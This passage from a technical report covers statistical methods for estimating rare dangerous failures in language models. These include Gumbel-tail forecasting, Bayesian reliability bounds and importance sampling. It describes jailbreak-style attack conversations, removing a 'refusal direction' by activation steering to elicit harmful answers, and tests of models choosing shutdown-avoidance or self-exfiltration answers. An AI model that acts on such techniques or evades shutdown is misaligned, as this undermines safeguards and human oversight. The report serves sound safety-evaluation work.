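|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought such systems would usually cost too much to have more than ten copies. A single failure is also too little evidence for a good estimate, and a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence.

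Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, and the model extrapolates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the failure rate was 0.98 per input after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. Their fitted line implied that each fix made failures about four times rarer, so the program would reach the flight computer's target of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 fixes.

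But the engineers can't fix the 23rd bug until it causes a failure, which would take about 10¹⁴ tests. At ten tests a second, that is 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume the trend continues perfectly over another 11 orders of magnitude, which nobody could check.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In Xingyu Zhao's example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing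 one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

The same is probably true of a language model whose developer finds harmful answers and trains them away. A long list of corrected failures shows that the model has improved but gives little information about the failures that remain.

### Are language models an exception?

Butler and Finelli noted that an extremely low failure rate can be measured in one case, when a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can test it quickly. They assumed the same target of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours and a tenth of a second per test. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing. The testing would take 32 years at one input an hour, 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month.

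They doubted the exception would matter much, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to judge whether each output is correct.

A language model fits the exception if we consider one user at a time. A person might send ten queries a day, while a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. If each test takes ten seconds and 10,000 run in parallel, the developer can finish 3.3 × 10⁸ tests in four days. Butler and Finelli's objection that test copies are expensive mostly no longer applies.

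Failure-free testing is impractical for the service as a whole. The service receives about 35,000 queries a second, 3,500 times as many as the flight computer. To run 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tests in a year, the developer would need 300 times the computing capacity that it uses to serve all its users.

Agents are harder to test because their tasks take longer. If each task lasts an hour, 3.3 × 10⁸ tests would take a million agents running in parallel about two weeks. Each agent would also need a realistic environment containing something the agent could irreversibly destroy, such as a convincing copy of a company's systems.

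Judging the results is a serious obstacle for both. Ashmore's automated test system could run about a million tests a second on each processor core without checking the results, but only 320 with checking. The software being tested was a control algorithm with a precise specification. Harmful answers have no such specification, and if people spent one minute judging each of 3.3 × 10⁸ answers, the work would take about 2,800 person-years. In practice, another model would have to do most of the judging.

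### What to believe after a clean test

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. To answer this with Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible they consider each failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

They first considered an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean test the observer gives high rates much less weight. Averaging over the rates that are still plausible gives

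P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without one. Before testing can show an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the system has to run for a billion hours without failing.

For the running example, we can replace hours with high-stakes queries, of which the service receives 110 million a year. After a million tests without a failure, this observer would give the service less than a 1% chance of a first year without a dangerous output. After 330 million such tests, the chance would be 75%.

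Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is unrealistic, but they show that an observer can draw a strong conclusion from a short test only by starting with nearly the same belief. In their example, a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running a million more without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before testing, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only four percentage points.

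### Where strong prior beliefs could come from

Such confidence would also need evidence. An engineer can make a bridge stronger than necessary and infer that it will hold under normal loads. Software has no comparable safety margin, because an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. A formal proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof may contain an error, and the specification may not match the real world.

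Another source is the record of similar products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose a developer has released 20 versions of a model and knows that none had a catastrophic shared fault. The chance that the next version has one would still be 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Reducing that chance to the running example's budget of 0.025% would take about 4,000 versions without such a fault. Littlewood and Strigini consider even the formula behind these figures optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two pieces of software are. The assumption is particularly weak for AI models, because each new generation is meant to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

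### Conservative Bayesian methods

Few people can honestly say how plausible they find every possible failure rate, so *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who can say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

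Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that a model's failure rate is no more than a goal g, and wants to know whether it is within a looser budget b. In the worst case, a good model has a rate of exactly g, and a bad model has one barely above b, where it is most likely to pass the tests by luck. After n clean tests, the odds that the model is within budget are then

θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n(b − g))

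The table shows what this means for a budget of 9 × 10⁻⁹ and a goal ten times stricter.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the budget |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 × 10⁸ |
| 80% | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 90% | 0.9 × 10⁸ |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing required to a feasible level. In this example, it cuts the number of tests by about half to three-quarters. But an assessor who claims 90% confidence in a rate below one in a billion has already assumed most of what the test was meant to establish. The method usefully makes that assumption explicit but provides no evidence for it.

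### When more clean tests reduce confidence

Under conservative methods, a long run of clean tests can lower confidence if the tests might not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which the Sizewell B nuclear plant used for its secondary protection system. It considers an assessor who mostly trusts the tests to be independent but gives a 5% chance that successes tend to follow successes. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls toward zero.

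A very long clean run has two possible explanations. The system may be excellent, or the tests may be unable to reveal a failure, perhaps because they are all too easy or the grader is wrong. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the first, so a system with a failure rate slightly above 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. The longer the clean run, the more plausible it becomes that the tests can't reveal failures, compared with the possibility that they can and the system is only moderately good.

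This is a worst case, and it doesn't apply if an assessor can rule out such strong dependence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a few failures can let confidence in a bound grow toward certainty, because they prove that the tests can produce a failure. An AI developer could get some of this benefit by planting known dangerous outputs among the test results and checking that the grader finds them.

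Milder dependence makes each test less informative. Suppose a developer writes a million different queries and has a model generate 330 variants of each, for a total of 330 million tests. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of judges shows that these tests are equivalent to only about 10 million independent ones.

### The grader's own errors

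A grader can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. When real failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. At a failure rate of 9 × 10⁻⁹, a test of 3.3 × 10⁸ queries would contain about three dangerous outputs. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would add 33,000 false alarms. Counting every flagged answer as a failure would then give a failure rate about 11,000 times too high. A grader alone can't measure a failure rate far below its false-alarm rate.

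People can correct this by checking every flagged answer, which would take about 550 hours at one minute each. Misses are worse because nobody looks at the answers the grader has passed. If the grader misses a fraction m of the real failures, a clean test supports an upper bound of only

3/n × 1 ÷ (1 − m)

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, and one that misses 90% makes it ten times looser. The developer can compensate with more tests, but only if they know the grader's miss rate. If a grader catches all 50 failures in a known set, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, but that would loosen the bound by only about 6%. The greater danger is that the grader always misses some kind of failure the set doesn't include, because then no number of tests will reveal it. This is especially likely when the grader is built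 on a model similar to the one it tests.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test system and the grader can be trusted.

The grader should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene needlessly. They found that a log that doesn't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously.

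### Each update weakens the evidence

A test result applies to the system tested. If the developer retrains the model, changes its standing instructions or gives it a new tool, the result is only indirect evidence about the changed system. Running the $3.3 million test on 20 versions a year would cost $66 million annually.

The problem is hardest to handle when a test has revealed a failure and the developer has fixed it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds that each recorded failure lowers the worst-case chance of future failure-free operation. Dropping the failure from the record after a fix therefore improves the result, but assumes that the fix worked. A more cautious developer would keep the failure on record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the running example, the developer would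 then need 5.3 × 10⁸ tests in total rather than 3.3 × 10⁸.

A worse case is possible, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that a long period of use without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. In some large software systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

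As a rough illustration, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model is within budget, and each update has a 5% chance of taking it over budget. Without new tests, the assessor's confidence would fall to 90% after one update and 57% after ten. Researchers have developed conservative methods for applying earlier evidence to a changed system, but some require an argument that the new version is at least as good as the old one. That is hard to show for a retrained model, because training can change its behavior in unintended ways.

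### Certified bounds for conversations

Researchers have begun to apply these intervals to dangerous outputs from language models. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced C3LLM, a method that estimates the chance that a random conversation leads a model to reveal something dangerous. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they had models write 100 related but less harmful queries and linked queries with similar meanings.

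They then defined four ways to generate a random conversation of five queries. One picked queries at random and sometimes added a jailbreak. Two followed the links from query to query, and one of these always ended close to the harmful goal. The fourth imitated an attacker who moves closer to the goal after each answer and retreats after a refusal. For each goal and method, they sampled 50 conversations, graded them with GPT-4o, and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

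The median result across goals varied widely. For cybercrime, the interval was 0 to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier under two of the methods, and 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 when the conversations included jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4's interval was 0.1% to 10.6% for weapons but reached 20% to 47% for cybercrime. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The high lower bounds are the most convincing results, because a few mistakes by the grader couldn't explain a failure rate above 70%. The low upper bounds are much less informative, because 7.1% is the lowest upper bound any model can get from 50 conversations, even with no failures. Lowering that bound to 9 × 10⁻⁹ would require about 8 million times as many conversations.

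The bounds also apply only to conversations generated in these ways, which resemble attacks more than everyday use. The study counts an answer as catastrophic if it reveals the dangerous information, even if no one could use it to cause a disaster.

*BEAVER* (2025) removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling a model's answers. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the chance that the model breaks a given rule. But it still has to sample the prompts. It used 300 for each task, so even if none of them were risky, the 95% upper bound on the share of risky prompts would be about 1%.

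### What to do when testing isn't enough

Engineers have argued for decades about what follows from these limits. Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either relax its requirements to levels that tests can confirm or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe two groups who would do without numerical estimates of the probability of design faults. Some engineers, whom they respect, think such estimates are infeasible and that demanding them wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. These engineers want better methods of assurance that don't involve numbers. Others cite the same difficulty to defend approval based on good process, as under DO-178.

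Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is itself a question about probabilities. They complain that hardly anyone collects the evidence that could settle it, such as how often a property engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. They think developers should state how confident they are and why, and let society decide whether to accept the risk, as with reactor protection systems.

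They do see some value in evidence of good process, because it can support the claim that a program has no faults, which may be plausible for a small, simple program. That argument doesn't work for a large language model, because nobody expects one to be faultless.

Ashmore shows how leaving out a program's failure rate can misdirect safety work. In the example, a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and B one of 10⁻². If engineers assume that A practically never fails, they will see C as the weak point and spend their money there. But if the evidence supports a rate of only 10⁻² for A, then A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), ten times as often as C. An estimate of A's failure rate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough for the engineers to decide where to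 spend.

AI developers can easily make the same mistake. If they assume that a model almost never produces a dangerous output, they will see little reason to improve the monitor that checks its outputs.

A cautious alternative is to cap the reliability that can be claimed for any piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines that let nobody assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. They later stressed that no single limit suits every system, and a developer with 3.3 × 10⁸ good tests could reasonably claim more. But if the developer in the running example accepted this limit, they would have to plan for 11,000 dangerous outputs a year from 110 million high-stakes queries. To keep accidents to one a century, the other barriers could let through no more than about one in a million of those outputs, and any software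 barrier would be subject to the same limit.

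## Forecast deployment risk from the riskiest test queries

A failure-free test records only that no answer failed. It ignores the information in near misses, because a query that nearly produced a dangerous output counts the same as one that never could. Engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a river's yearly high-water marks. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the same branch of statistics to language models, using the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the risk over many more.

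### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts from each test query's elicitation probability p, the probability that this one query produces the unwanted behavior when the model samples an answer. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses still have a p slightly above zero. The developer takes a random sample of queries like those the model will receive, estimates p for each, and converts it into a score (all logarithms here are natural):

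ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores cannot forecast a probability above 1. The score is −2.63 when p is 10⁻⁶, −2.22 when p is 10⁻⁴, and 0.37 when p is 0.5.

The developer then keeps the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is from its rank. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

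log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The developer finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten points.

To extend the line to a deployment of n queries, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so aQ(n) + b = −log n, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues' formula has log n − b in the brackets, which appears to be a sign error because it doesn't follow from the previous line of their derivation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the same formula as this report.

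Suppose a test finds that the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 query. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when queries become ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third with every further factor of ten.

| Rarity of the query | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
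| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 0.065 (forecast) |
| 1 in a billion | 0.81 | 0.45 (forecast) |

Here a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. With the printed sign, the formula would give the 1-in-1,000 query a probability of 99%, but the test measured 0.01%.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among all n queries in the deployment. Its forecast is the probability at Q(n), which in the example is 6.5% for a million queries.

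The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The developer finds it by reading the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share of queries. In the example, one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behavior more often than not, so a service with 3 billion queries a day would receive about one such query a day.

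The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n queries once. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulating a deployment. They take the failure probabilities for common queries from the test and those for rarer queries from the line.

Aggregate risk is the measure that matters for a failure budget, because the average elicitation probability is the failure rate per query. If the line in the example held for all queries, that average would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would produce no failures 99.9% of the time. But a million queries would have a 74% chance of producing at least one failure, even though the 1-in-a-million query fails only 6.5% of the time. More than 90% of the expected failures would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000. If the queries were the high-stakes ones from the running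 example, the model's failure rate would be about 150 times the budget of 9 × 10⁻⁹.

### Why a straight line?

Extreme value theory studies the largest of many random values. Its central theorem is that as the number of values grows, the distribution of the largest one (after rescaling) can converge to only three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as that value increases. The Fréchet family has heavier tails, and the Weibull family has an upper limit.

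The straight line comes from the Gumbel formula. A Gumbel variable with location μ and spread β is at most x with probability e^(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). For large x, the probability of exceeding x is therefore close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is −x/β + μ/β. This is a line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

The theorem doesn't determine which family a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel by analogy with training, where the log of a language model's average error falls roughly linearly with the log of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest that −log p for the worst query might fall the same way. The analogy is only a plausible guess, and the better evidence for Gumbel is that many of their measured tails look straight.

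A Gumbel limit wouldn't guarantee a straight line over a long distance either. The largest of many normally distributed values follows a Gumbel distribution in the limit, but the tail of a normal distribution is curved, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. A line through its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values would put the 1-in-a-billion value at 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the true figure is 6.0.

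### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give out dangerous information about 10 chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, all of which date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

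In separate experiments, they looked for misaligned actions. They wrote 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown (self-preservation), and copying the model's own weights or important data elsewhere (self-exfiltration). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant. Here each set of instructions counted as a query, and its elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

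As a baseline, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test queries. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries rather than the riskiest ones. The table gives each method's average log-scale error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
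| Dangerous information, behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The forecasts behind the average of 47 in the first row varied widely in accuracy. Across all settings, 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. For the average to be 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

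The method underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. The method leans further toward overestimates than that comparison suggests, because the worst of n queries has a 63% chance of exceeding the true 1-in-n level. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it makes the forecasts less useful for showing that a model is within budget.

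For misaligned actions, the worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have pushed the model above a 50% chance of a misaligned action. In those cases, the average error rose to 14 points for the worst-query forecasts and 18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the baseline did about as well. They also concede that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

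The forecasts were somewhat useful for red-teaming. With a fixed budget, a tester can send many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one. The forecasts identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Ten points and a long extrapolation

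These experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. A developer with 1,000 test queries would need the line to hold over five orders of magnitude to cover a year of high-stakes queries in the running example, and over nine to cover all queries. Jones and colleagues say that checking forecasts at that scale would require generating millions to billions of queries. They expect the method to work at that scale too, because on a log scale a much larger deployment requires only slightly more extrapolation.

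That seems too optimistic. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 cover one order of magnitude, from the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. A forecast for the 1-in-a-billion query extends the line by six more. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten points determine its slope only to within about 30%. In the example, an error of that size would move the 1-in-a-billion forecast from 45% to anywhere between 19% and 68%.

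A curved tail could throw the forecast off by far more. Statisticians describe a tail's shape with the tail index, which is 0 for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula to plan sample sizes. By that formula, an index estimated from ten points has a standard error of about 0.3. Curves with indices of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 can all pass through the two measured points in the example, but they put the 1-in-a-billion query at 0.2%, 45% and nearly 100%, respectively.

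The Gumbel-tail method avoids this noise by fixing the index at 0, but then it can't be used to check whether 0 is correct. Zhou's results show that 100 extreme values can be too few for that check. In a pilot with that many, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and the data passed a standard test of fit. With 1,500, the difference shrank to 0.009.

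Zhou's larger samples offer some support for the Gumbel assumption. After correcting a distortion caused by scores bunching near their maximum, Zhou found tail indices between −0.18 and 0 for four open models. These tails are close to Gumbel or slightly lighter, and lighter tails lead to overestimates. But the scores measured the toxicity of single answers, and they may behave differently from elicitation probabilities.

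### One sentence as a stand-in for harm

Most of the experiments on dangerous information measured the probability of one sentence the researchers had written in advance, or of a key word within it. This takes one calculation per query, but a model could phrase the same information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut and propose computationally efficient ways to estimate the chance of any harmful answer.

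Jones and colleagues anticipated the objection with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted every answer that contained the key word as harmful. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. When the worst test query produced harmful answers less than half the time but the worst query in the simulated deployment did so more than half the time, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. This is encouraging, but the deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and a few hundred answers can't measure probabilities far below 1%. The count would also have included refusals that mentioned the key word.

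Angell and colleagues tried forecasting without assuming any tail shape. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The method also can't forecast a probability higher than the highest in the test, because it assumes no tail shape.

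### When real queries contain something new

The most serious weakness is that a small test may contain no examples of a kind of query that appears in deployment. Suppose one query in 100 million uses a trick that makes the model fail every time. If these are high-stakes queries, the trick alone produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, above the budget of 9 × 10⁻⁹. A test of a million queries would miss the trick 99% of the time, and the scores of the other queries would show no sign of it.

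Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta release, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. But the trick in this example would make a forecast wrong even if the distribution never changed.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and they found no trend with model size. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

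This is the opposite of the bias that Jones and colleagues found, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors suggests why. Random noise tends to make a line fitted to ten points too steep, which leads to overestimates, while a kind of query missing from the test set leads to underestimates. The queries in the original experiments on dangerous information all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than the prompts of thousands of strangers. An offensive first word is far less serious than a catastrophe, but a developer has to forecast how a model will respond to real users' queries.

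A high forecast is therefore more informative than a low one. A forecast 150 times over budget gives the developer good reason to investigate before release, but a forecast well within budget may be low because the test missed the dangerous queries.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight lines may reflect variation among the prompts in a data set more than variation in a model's answers. A forecast could still be right, because deployment risk depends on both. But a line fitted to one set of queries would be a poor guide to the same model's risk on another.

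### Later uses

Other researchers have mostly treated the method as one tool among several. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using more precise estimates of elicitation probabilities as its inputs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates differently, from a few attempts at each harmful request to many. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead measures how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that such direct measurement loses precision when behaviors are rare enough, which is the problem forecasting is meant to address.

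Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that forecasts about it become accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 was an unusually strong attack that a test of 44 prompts would usually miss. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

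This training requires a deployment-sized set of queries that includes the rare kinds, so it can't protect against a trick that nobody has thought of. It can also backfire. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard that stops the training from raising risk scores, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

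## Estimate rates too small to sample

A forecast from the riskiest test queries is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities it uses, and measuring small probabilities by plain sampling takes a very large number of answers. To estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 3%, a developer would need about a billion answers to the same query. Under favorable conditions, importance sampling needs about a thousand.

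### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws answers from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the sampler gives it. Each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), so the estimate from n samples is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures

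Suppose an agent freeing up disk space deletes a production database once in a million runs, and the sampler deletes it in half of its runs. Each deletion then has a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of 1,000 samples contain a deletion, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate.

The estimate is right on average if the sampler can produce every failure the model can, but a single test can still be far off. Suppose the agent also deletes the backups nine times in a million runs, which raises the true failure rate to 10⁻⁵, while the sampler does so only once in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 tests of this size, no sample deletes the backups, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. In the remaining test, one sample deletes them with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to 0.009, which is 900 times too high. These errors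 cancel out over many tests, but a developer runs only one. That test will probably contain about 500 database deletions and no backup deletions, so the estimated error will be just 3%.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They derive a formula that separates it from the problem of seeing too few failures:

(standard error ÷ true rate)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of samples that are failures. D is zero if the sampler produces failures in the same proportions as the model does, and grows as the proportions diverge. With only the database deletions, r is one half and D is zero. Adding the backups raises D to about 400,000, and the standard error becomes 28 times the true rate. A sampler that fails more often doesn't help much if it keeps producing the same kind of failure.

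Long answers make the proportions hard to control. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the sampler makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the model does, the answer's weight is about 1/14,000. So the sampler has to fail far more often than the model while otherwise writing very much like it.

Grading errors can still ruin the estimate. In the database example, about half the samples are harmless, and each has a weight of about 2 because the model behaves harmlessly twice as often as the sampler. If the grader marked just one of them as a failure, the estimate would rise by 0.002, which is 2,000 times the true rate. But people could check all 1,000 samples by hand, which they couldn't do with a billion.

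### A less safe copy as the sampler

Angell and colleagues made their sampler from the model they were testing. They recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages was a "refusal direction". When they removed part of that direction from the activations, the model complied with harmful requests more often. This technique, called activation steering, requires no training.

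Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but they may differ from those the original model would give. The researchers therefore let the sampler mix in the original model's token probabilities, or write only the opening of an answer and leave the rest to the original model. They tuned the steering strength and other settings automatically on a tenth of the requests.

They tested this on the same five open models and 313 harmful requests as the experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests on a single try and to 74% within 10,000 tries. Estimates from 1,000 steered samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 steered samples. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

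The same approach worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest. Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

The method's accuracy for rates below 10⁻⁴ is unknown. The researchers checked it against 10,000 plain samples, and one harmful answer among 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. They also excluded from the comparison every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors often don't have.

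### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 19% with one of the rewordings, an increase of about 200,000 times.

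Plain sampling confirmed that wording matters. In 100 tries at each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimated failure rates. The very low estimates deserve less trust. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. A sampler that missed the model's usual ways of failing could also produce a number that low.

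A developer therefore can't judge a request from one wording. To forecast the risk of untested rewordings, Angell and colleagues looked at how the elicitation probability varied across the tested ones. If F(t) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, then

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)^n

If 99.9% of queries have an elicitation probability of at most 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds 10%.

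The researchers also describe how to extend the method to whole conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from every turn. They had too little computing power to try it.

### Training the sampler

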